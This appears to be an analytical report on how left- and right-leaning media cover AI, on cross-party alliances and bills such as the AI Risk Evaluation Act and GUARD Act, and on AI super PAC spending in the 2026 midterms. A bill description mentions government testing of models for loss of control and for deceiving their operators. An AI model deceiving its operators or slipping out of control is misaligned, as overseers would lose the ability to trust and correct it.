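*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023) analyzed 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones. The articles mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" and appeared between May 2019 and May 2021, according to PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023). The liberal-leaning outlets included The New York Times and The Washington Post, and the conservative-leaning ones included The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post (DT Next, *Liberal media more negative towards AI than conservative media*).

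Yi and her co-authors think concern about social bias explains the difference in tone. Liberal outlets wrote more about AI worsening racial and other biases, and this statistically accounted for the difference. Coverage also became more negative after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, when bias was getting much more news coverage. But the pandemic and a presidential campaign were under way in the same months, so the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of Floyd's death.

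A newspaper's type, as well as its politics, may affect how it covers AI. The Wall Street Journal is a business paper, and business papers probably run more stories about products and investment. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three major American dailies, found that articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. A paper with many such articles would seem more positive about AI regardless of its editors' politics.

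Shaikh and Moran's *Recognize the bias?* (2022) examined coverage of facial recognition in 451 articles from 23 American outlets. According to Jacobson and colleagues' summary, left-leaning outlets were more likely to stress the technology's risks, while right-leaning outlets were more likely to promote its security benefits and warn about abuse by authoritarian governments abroad. Right-leaning outlets therefore associated the danger more with foreign states than with American police or companies. Someone who sees the danger that way could reasonably conclude that the United States should build the technology faster.

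South Korea's conservative media also concentrated on the positive side of AI and its value for development, according to *Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?* (Chang, 2024). The evidence from Britain is mixed. A 2018 study found that right-leaning outlets wrote about economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones wrote about discrimination and privacy, but a later study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarization.

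### Different dangers, 2022 to 2024

The most detailed American comparison covers January 2022 to October 2024. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected online articles about AI and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out those that described a harm and sort the harms into seven categories. The model's sorting scored 0.90 against 300 harms they had labeled by hand, where 1 is perfect agreement. The American part of the sample has 7,893 articles from 69 outlets.

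The table compares outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as left with those it rates as right, leaving out the milder categories in between. An article can count in more than one row.

| Harm the article describes | Left outlets | Right outlets | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic or environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% | +11.0 |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% | −6.9 |
| Discrimination or toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% | −11.2 |
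| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | +0.8 |

Surprisingly, right-wing outlets wrote about discrimination more often than left-wing ones, but the two mostly covered different things. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had pictured the founding fathers as people of color and that ChatGPT was skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of color and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. A poll asking whether AI is biased could therefore show Republicans and Democrats agreeing even if they had different victims in mind. Coverage of malicious use was divided in a similar way, with right-wing outlets worrying about government making AI "woke" and left-wing outlets about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories.

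In coverage of AI safety, right-wing outlets raised more extreme dangers, including mass harm, extinction and losing control of civilization. Left-wing outlets wrote more about unreliable systems, such as chatbots whose safeguards users can easily break. These are only examples, so they don't show how common such articles were, but fear of losing control of AI was evidently not a left-wing subject in those years.

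The table allows only a rough comparison. Only 5.8% of the American articles, about 460, came from outlets rated as right, and paywalled articles are missing. If every article is treated as independent, each difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. The true margin is wider because articles from the same outlet tend to resemble each other, so the 7-point difference on malicious use may not be real. Every article in the comparison describes a harm, so the percentages can't show which side writes about AI's dangers more often.

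The result also depends on which outlets count as right-leaning. Right-center outlets wrote about socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other group, at 40.2%. Combining the two left categories and the two right categories gives 37.5% for the left and 37.2% for the right, so the 11-point difference nearly disappears. That difference is therefore between a small group of strongly right-wing outlets and all the others, including the moderate right.

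Paluch did combine the categories and found that tone became more negative at about the same rate in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. This doesn't contradict Yi and her co-authors, because equal declines would leave an existing gap in place, but it suggests that the gap wasn't widening.

Paluch also reports that in the month after ChatGPT's release, the trend in tone turned upward in left-leaning outlets and downward in right-leaning ones, compared with the month before. One-month comparisons in this data are probably too noisy to trust as evidence that a partisan split was starting. The same method produces an implausible result for GPT-1, a 2018 model that few people outside the field noticed. The estimated change for centrist outlets was 0.258 standard deviations a day, which would add up to nearly 8 standard deviations in a month.

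### Examples from recent coverage

An outlet's view of AI policy may depend on whose policy it is. AllSides' *Media bias alert two different narratives one shared fear* cites a 2023 CNN headline about Joe Biden's executive order, which said the White House "tackles" AI. Fox News described a Democratic AI policy as "control", but used the phrase "US Will Win" in an article about one of Trump's orders. These examples don't measure how common the pattern is, since anyone can find a few articles that fit. The pattern does resemble polling, in which the party with more confidence in government regulation of AI changed when the presidency changed parties.

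Conservative commentators disagreed about AI in 2026. Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* (2026) quotes a dozen hosts and guests who criticized AI or data centers and nine who defended them. The podcaster Megyn Kelly said she was "very worried about AI" and spoke of an "existential threat" to human life. Tucker Carlson said developers had told the public that AI would end human autonomy, jobs and the economy. Matt Walsh of The Daily Wire asked what good it would do to beat China if millions of people lost their jobs and the government could watch everyone.

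Walsh's colleague Ben Shapiro, by contrast, argued that AI would lower prices, and Greg Gutfeld of Fox News said it would create as many jobs as it destroyed. Dan Bongino accepted that data centers were unpopular but said the country had no choice, because China would use advanced AI to attack American banks and water plants. Glenn Beck, who had signed an open letter calling for limits on AI, also defended data centers as a way to stay ahead of China. Two co-hosts of the PBD Podcast disagreed on the same day, one saying data centers deserved their bad reputation and the other saying people living nearby might need earmuffs.

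Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, chose these quotations, so the count of twelve against nine isn't evidence of the overall balance. Not all the critics were worried about safety. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that AI hadn't raised company profits. But the quotations do show that a conservative audience could hear serious warnings about AI from people it trusted, and that anyone who listened to both Kelly and Shapiro got no single party cue.

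By Media Matters' account, Fox's coverage of data centers had become more one-sided by the summer of 2026. Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* reports that in 2025 and early 2026, the channel sometimes treated opposition as a local matter of water, electricity and land use. It then increasingly presented opponents as a threat to American competitiveness or national security. Berger's *Fox personalities blame “far-left activists” and China for driving data center opposition* describes similar claims on both Fox channels in July 2026. By then, the network had apologized on air for a guest's unsupported claim that China was paying opponents of a data center in Utah.

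If Fox was trying to turn Republicans against the protesters, it had little success by July, when the Annenberg survey found that Republican opposition to nearby data centers had grown since the spring. But the survey includes many Republicans who don't watch Fox, so the segments may still have influenced regular viewers.

### A count for 2025 and 2026

Much of the data needed to compare AI coverage in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets already exists. *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) sorted 1.1 million articles from November 2022 to June 2026 into frames such as risk, innovation and economic competition. The paper compared regions of the world rather than left and right, but its data include each article's web address, so a researcher could match the American addresses to ratings of outlets' political leaning and get a first answer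 fairly quickly. That answer would not cover television or podcasts, and the paper's automatic method found a clear frame in only 41% of the articles.

The GDELT Project's search of on-screen television text could count mentions of AI as it did mentions of Trump, but AI isn't among the twelve or so subjects it published. Stanford HAI's *Scrutinizing Cable News* (2020) describes another tool, which searches transcripts of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC back to 2010. Broadcast networks would be a useful baseline. Knowledge at Wharton's *Has media bias become more prevalent in cable news* reports that, in an earlier ten-year comparison, they gave a larger share of their segments to less partisan topics, including technology, than cable news did. If Fox News and MS NOW now gave AI a larger share of their time than the broadcast networks did, that would suggest the subject had become political.

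Besides counting mentions, the study would need people to read or listen to a random sample of items from each outlet, including the big newspapers and the most popular podcasts on both sides. Two people should code each item separately, without knowing where it came from. They would record whether it dealt with loss of control, jobs, data centers, children or China, who or what it blamed, and whether it favored restricting AI companies. The search terms would have to include "ChatGPT", "data center" and "superintelligence", since a search for "artificial intelligence" alone misses a growing share of the coverage.

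If about a quarter of stories mention a given danger, a sample of about 600 stories each from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets would measure the difference between them with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If similarity within outlets doubles the variance, the same precision would require about 1,200 from each side. The most useful period to sample would be the months before and after September 2026, when Trump opposed a slowdown that several AI companies had asked for. If conservative outlets followed him, their stories should have shifted from jobs and loss of control towards China. Linking such a shift to public opinion would also require polling from before and after it that asked the same questions about AI and recorded where people get their news.

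## Alliances of populist conservatives and progressives against the AI industry

Conservative politicians, like conservative commentators, are divided over AI. Some senators, governors and activists on the right oppose the Trump administration's policy of regulating AI lightly. On the left, progressives who want to restrain AI companies disagree with Democrats who are closer to the industry. In late 2025, NBC News' *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties* described a conflict within the parties rather than between them. Critics from both sides have signed the same statement and sponsored some of the same bills. If enough politicians joined them, AI might never become a partisan issue.

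### Divisions inside the parties

In July 2025, The Dispatch described a split among Republicans. Traditional Republicans who dislike regulation and hawks who want to compete with China were on one side, and populists who worry about jobs and others who fear AI's effects on society were on the other. Trump has tried to satisfy both sides. Working-class voters put him in office, as the Daily Herald points out, but technology and business leaders have become some of his closest allies.

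Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the most prominent populist critic in Congress. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes him as betting that children's safety, fears about jobs and rising costs can turn his party against Big Tech. Hawley may run for president in 2028 and would benefit if he is right. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank, Hawley urged Republicans to act in a June 2026 speech to administration officials near the White House, hours after Trump invited companies to submit their models for voluntary review. Steve Bannon, the architect of Trump's 2016 victory, holds no office, but his podcast lets politicians like Hawley speak directly to Trump's supporters.

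Democrats disagree about how hard to attack the industry. In December 2025, Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to data center construction, probably the first member of Congress to do so (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). A few weeks later, eleven advocacy groups complained to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, that the heads of the party's new AI commission had deep ties to Big Tech. One of them, Ted Lieu, later introduced the bill requiring a way to shut down powerful AI systems, so a Democrat whom activists consider too close to the industry can evidently still take catastrophic risk seriously. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) quotes a Democratic staffer who thought that simply condemning data centers would look one-sided.

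Unions are a major Democratic interest group, which gives progressives an advantage in this argument. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told NOTUS that people could see AI as an attack on organized labor.

Democratic governors differ too. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has courted data center companies and started a pilot program with OpenAI, according to Patheos' *AI as Political Issue*. Kathy Hochul worked with Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator, to make New York the first state with a data center moratorium. Hochul's order lasts one year, though Gonzalez wanted three. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Gonzalez then took her campaign for a longer pause into Republican parts of the state.

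### Stopping federal preemption

The alliance has been most successful at blocking federal preemption of state AI laws. Opponents of the 2025 moratorium needed only a few Republican votes in the Senate, and conservatives were better placed than progressives to win them. The Texas Tribune reported that Hawley went on Bannon's podcast and promised to get the moratorium out of the budget bill. Bannon fought it alongside the activist Mike Davis, and Nguyen gives Bannon much of the credit in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

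Republicans who opposed the moratorium disagreed with powerful people in their own party. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, supported it, as did tech companies and venture capitalists, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

Nusca (2025), in *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*, reported that top Republicans also rejected Trump's attempt to revive preemption that November. The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) credited a coalition of Republicans with keeping it out of the defense bill. Senators Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson, who had all taken part in the first fight over preemption, celebrated in Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*.

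People can block a proposal together without agreeing on an alternative. John Cornyn of Texas had concerns about the 2025 moratorium but was also reluctant to have Washington regulate AI. Hawley objected in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision* that he had thought Republicans were "the party of individual rights", but after the defense bill fight he said he agreed that Congress should create one national standard. A progressive who wanted strict state laws could vote with either of them.

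### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it.

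*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists many of the signatories of the call to ban superintelligent AI. They include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) interpreted Bannon's support as a sign that unease may be growing on the populist right. None of the signatories Hardin names was a sitting member of Congress.

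The statement is a single sentence, so people could sign it for different reasons. Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, but he wanted rapid development of AI tools that help cure disease. Russell described the proposal as only a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The statement doesn't mention jobs, China, or which government would enforce the ban.

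On the same day, the institute released a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone who didn't choose the status quo, which probably includes people with no opinion. The 64% figure is therefore a better measure of support for the statement.

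Much of the visible cooperation between left and right depends on this one organization. In March 2026 it announced "pro-human" principles with conservative and progressive groups, and in September it organized the conference in Washington where Sanders and Bannon both spoke.

The institute also partners with Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida and a critic of rapid AI development. In March 2026 DeSantis directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. He could order this himself, but the wider AI protections he wanted needed the legislature's approval and stalled there.

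### Hawley's bills with Democrats

Backing Hawley's joint bills is a bigger commitment than backing the statement was, because the bills specify what government would do. The table compares three of them with Sanders's data center bill, counting lead sponsors and cosponsors together.

| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Make developers of the largest models take part in federal testing | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Still in committee in June 2026 |
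| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Let people sue developers for harm | 1 Republican, 2 Democrats, 1 independent | No vote by August 2026 |
| GUARD Act, October 2025 | Ban AI companions for minors | 6 Republicans, 10 Democrats | Passed committee 22–0 in April 2026, then waited for a floor vote |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, 2026 | Halt construction until Congress passes safeguards | Senate: 1 independent; House: 15 Democrats | Still in committee in August 2026 |

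The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, is the toughest of his three bills. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would test for loss of control and for models that deceive their operators. It would also prepare options for extreme cases, including nationalization, which is not a typical Republican policy.

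Blackburn became the bill's second Republican sponsor in March 2026, almost six months after its introduction, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and 14 other Republicans on the committee had not signed on by June. By contrast, a bill from the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, would let companies seek ten-year waivers from federal regulations, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

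Dick Durbin of Illinois, the second-ranking Senate Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act with Hawley. The bill would let people sue an AI developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous product, according to PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*. Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, joined later, but no other Republican did.

Both lead sponsors emphasized children. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025), and Durbin praised the parties' agreement on protecting children online. The bill also covers adults, and harms such as property damage and lost money. In the terms Jacobson and her co-authors use for state legislation, the sponsors placed a broad liability bill in a policy area where the parties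 already get along. But Republicans were divided over whether to hold platforms liable for harm to children or rely on transparency and parental controls, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

The GUARD Act got much further, probably because it is narrower. It would ban companion chatbots for minors, require every chatbot to disclose that it isn't human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* (2026), Hawley said the committee had approved it despite heavy last-minute lobbying by the industry. Civil liberties groups also opposed it, calling its language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

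The GUARD Act's sponsors, as listed on BillTrack50, include Mike Lee of Utah, whom NOTUS used as an example of a member with a positive view of AI, and Mark Warner of Virginia, a centrist Democrat. Support for the bill therefore extends well beyond populists and progressives, and a vote for it is weak evidence of a senator's view of the industry.

### Sanders's data center bill

No conservative in Congress sponsored Sanders's bill for a moratorium on AI data centers. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists him as its only sponsor in the Senate, where he introduced it in March 2026. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists 15 sponsors there, all Democrats, who make up only about 7% of the party's House members. AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*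 (2026) described the bill from the start as unlikely to advance.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* was hard for a conservative to support. It would let construction resume only after Congress had met several conditions. Government would have to approve AI products before their release. New laws would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. Future data centers could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and they would need local consent and union labor.

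A Republican might well like the parts of Sanders's bill about electricity bills, subsidies and local consent, but couldn't support them without also accepting the rest. The lack of Republican sponsors therefore doesn't show that Republicans would reject a simpler pause. Sanders doesn't seem to have written the bill with Republicans in mind. Its findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence and credit Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", but don't mention Bannon or Beck.

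Outside Congress, some conservatives campaign against data centers. Humans First, a group chaired by longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organized protests in July 2026 that also drew liberals with anti-Trump signs. Conservative outlets disowned the group, and critics accused it of being a front for the left. One person familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

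### Shared complaints, different remedies

Sanders and Bannon sound most alike on corporate power. At the September conference, Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, 2026). Sanders had earlier called tech billionaires "oligarchs" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

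Sanders and Bannon disagree about how to deal with China, though both would restrict its access to American AI hardware. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause development of advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to rules at home. Sanders's bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to any country without safeguards comparable to those it would require in the United States, which would rule out China and probably most American allies. He wants the ban to stop an international race, whereas Bannon wants to keep American technology out of Chinese hands.

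*AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that they also disagree about who should act. Sanders wanted legislation, while Bannon wanted Trump to use his executive powers because writing a law would be complicated and slow. Neither approach looked promising that week, since the House was about to leave until after the elections and Trump had just called fears of an existential threat "a hoax". Executive action has since progressed further than legislation, with the White House demanding outside safety audits in December.

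Other shared concerns also lead to different policies:

- **Work.** Hawley has proposed making companies disclose layoffs related to AI, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026). Sanders wants laws to prevent the layoffs and redistribute the gains.
- **Religion and human dignity.** Evangelical signatories of the 2025 statement spoke of morality and human flourishing. Ocasio-Cortez also talks about choosing humanity over profit, but her examples are surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.
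- **States' rights.** For some Republicans, leaving AI to the states is a matter of principle. Progressives defend state AI laws too, but Sanders's moratorium would stop construction even in a state that wanted more data centers.
- **The environment.** Terri Sewell, an Alabama Democrat, backed the moratorium partly because of data centers' demand for water. Republican Senator Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma told NOTUS that some Democrats were putting climate change ahead of winning the AI race.

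Children's safety is the main exception, because Hawley and his Democratic partners agree on both the problem and what the law should say. Surveillance may be another. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, hopes to work with libertarian Republicans to close loopholes that let data brokers collect Americans' information through corporations. These likely partners are a different group from the populists around Bannon.

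### People against elites, or a few exceptions?

Voters are the first reason to think the alliance could last. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue that AI sets populists against a partnership between government and big technology companies. In their view, Trump's order against state AI laws served economic elites at the expense of the consumers his movement claims to defend. They also point to local fights over data centers in states such as Arizona and Michigan, where progressives and Trump supporters have taken the same side.

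Neither party could easily claim a conflict like that as its own, because both have politicians with ties to the industry. Republican voters also became more opposed to nearby data centers in 2026, while Trump was promoting them. If politicians eventually follow their voters, other Republicans may come to share Hawley's position. Nathan Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that the opposition was still local when they wrote.

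A skeptic would reply that officeholders make the laws, and hardly any Republican officeholders have joined these alliances. Of the 53 Republican senators, only Hawley and Blackburn sponsored either the AI Risk Evaluation Act or the AI LEAD Act. Most Republicans in the NOTUS database were positive about AI, including Vince Fong of California, who called the president's leadership on it "critical". Republican leaders also decided which bills reached the floor. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress might need to impose guardrails, but he ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose the race".

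So far, the skeptic's account fits Congress better. None of the joint bills has become law, and the only one with more than two Republican sponsors is about children. But a small faction can be decisive when it only has to block something, as the fights over preemption showed.

Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act showed that Republican support for oversight isn't limited to populists. The incoming Democratic majorities in Congress could hold floor votes that Republican leaders never scheduled. Hawley and Blumenthal would first have to reintroduce the AI Risk Evaluation Act, since unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress. A roll call on the bill would show how many Republicans are willing to vote for it.

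## AI money and AI as an issue in the 2026 midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of the Congress that will decide what happens to bills like Hawley's. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over AI data centers had helped them win. People in the AI industry put tens of millions of dollars into the campaign through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. If AI had become a partisan issue, most of that money should have favored one party, and only the other party's candidates should have run against AI.

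### Two networks with an arm for each party

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and a married couple, Greg and Anna Brockman. Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI.

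Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so both evidently wanted allies in both parties. Their biggest fight was over the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge gives a somewhat lower total for the race,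 $21.3 million, which is still about two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The amounts that Stan and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, give for individual races cover about $31 million of it and allow a partial split by party:

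| Network | For Democrats | Against Democrats | For Republicans | Against Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | – | $8.1 million | $5.9 million | – |
| Public First | $15 million | – | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |

Both Democratic figures consist entirely of spending for or against Bores. The table also leaves out a lot of spending on safe seats, and Leading the Future supported some Democrats. Still, Public First spent twice as much helping Republicans as opposing them, even though it wants the stronger rules that Democrats more often favor. The two networks disagree about regulation, but neither chose a party on that basis.

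Some smaller groups sided with one party. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, backed Republicans in several Senate races. In one Kansas ad, it promoted AI and warned that politicians like Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, instead ran ads against candidates of both parties.

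Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the two big networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject of AI.

### How the candidates they backed did

White's early count, published the morning after the election, found that crypto and AI super PACs were on the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. At least one more race had gone against them by November 13, when White (2026) published a fuller analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

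Most of the money spent on those losses came from the cryptocurrency industry, which accounted for $170 million of the two industries' combined $250 million. Crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. White lists no AI money in three of the nine losses: the Ohio and Texas Senate races and Wisconsin's 1st District. AI money in the other six came to about $7 million, roughly a tenth of the total spent on all nine.

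The next table takes the twelve races in White's early count and keeps only the AI money.

| Race | AI group and amount | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 (primary) | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
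| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 (primary) | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Don Davis (D) | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
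| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 (primary) | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000; You Can Push Back, $977,000 (primary) | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |

Seven of the eight Republicans lost and both Democrats won. Public First backed a Republican who lost in Alabama and opposed one who lost in Colorado, so a candidate's party predicts these results better than the backer's view of regulation does. Stan cites Fortune's similar finding that most Republicans backed by either side lost in the closest races. These Republicans were running in competitive seats in a very bad year for their party, and might well have lost without any AI money.

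A super PAC's overall win rate is even less informative. White found that the main crypto network, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The AI networks also preferred safe seats. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

### South Carolina, Ohio and Michigan

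Graham's defeat in South Carolina was the AI industry's largest loss in a competitive general election. Stan puts the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, more than White's early figure, and some of that money went to the Republican runoff. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline". The nickname made AI part of the campaign, but as an attack over data centers rather than the dangers of AI systems.

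The argument about data centers lasted much longer in Ohio's Senate race, though the race drew no AI super PAC money. Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". According to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), Brown's supporters accused Husted of giving corporations $2.5 billion in tax breaks and driving up electric bills.

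Husted had championed data centers as lieutenant governor. In the Senate, he introduced a bill to protect customers from the higher rates data centers can cause, but he denied having changed position, saying he had always held the companies accountable. In an August memo, his own party's Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". By the end of the campaign, both candidates said they wanted to protect people from higher bills, so they were arguing mainly about Husted's record. Brown won by about five points, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026).

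Michigan's race came closest to being a contest over AI itself. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI. He called AI the most important issue heading into Election Day, linked it to jobs and the cost of living, and attacked his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, over Elon Musk's involvement in the race. El-Sayed won, so a candidate can evidently take that position and win a competitive state, but one result isn't enough to tell how many votes the position gained or lost him.

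### Did only Democrats run against AI?

Both parties attacked data centers, but Democrats attacked them much more in the general election. NPR used data from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, to total the spending on ads that mentioned data centers in races for governor, House and Senate from January to August. Just over $22 million supported Republicans and just over $21 million supported Democrats.

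The arguments were also much the same. An ad for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, promised to protect families from data centers that raise utility rates. One for David Crowley, the Democratic candidate in Wisconsin, promised to stop them from making energy bills "skyrocket".

But more than half of the Republican money went to Georgia. Six of the nine ads about data centers in the governor's race there attacked Burt Jones, who lost the Republican runoff. Much of the apparent balance between the parties may therefore come from Republicans fighting each other in one state.

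*Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) cites AdImpact figures showing that Democrats spent $140 million on general election ads about data centers, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. Democrats accounted for 83% of the two parties' spending, up from about 49% in NPR's figures. The two periods may overlap, and the later total includes at least one state legislative race, but neither is likely to explain such a large change. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing.

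Republican campaigns offered no opposing message. When Otterbein and Thompson asked AdImpact for any ad that made an overtly positive case for data centers, the firm couldn't identify one. Trump and many other Republicans do defend the facilities, but evidently no campaign thought their case worth paying to broadcast. In 2026, Democratic candidates talked a lot about the problem of data centers, while Republican candidates preferred other subjects. This differs from climate change, where the two parties' voters disagree about whether there is a problem.

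Few of the ads seem to have been about the risks of AI itself. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats used messages about holding tech companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The most common theme linked Big Tech and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some candidates warned about AI's dangers or talked about protecting children. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to campaign this way, and it looked only at Democratic campaigns.

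Congressional ads in September were most often about the cost of living and taxes, not AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026).

### Did a backlash decide the election?

Surveys of voters differ widely on how much AI mattered. The table combines results from Lundry and from Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

| Survey | What voters said | Share |
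|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Those positions influenced their vote at all | 33% |
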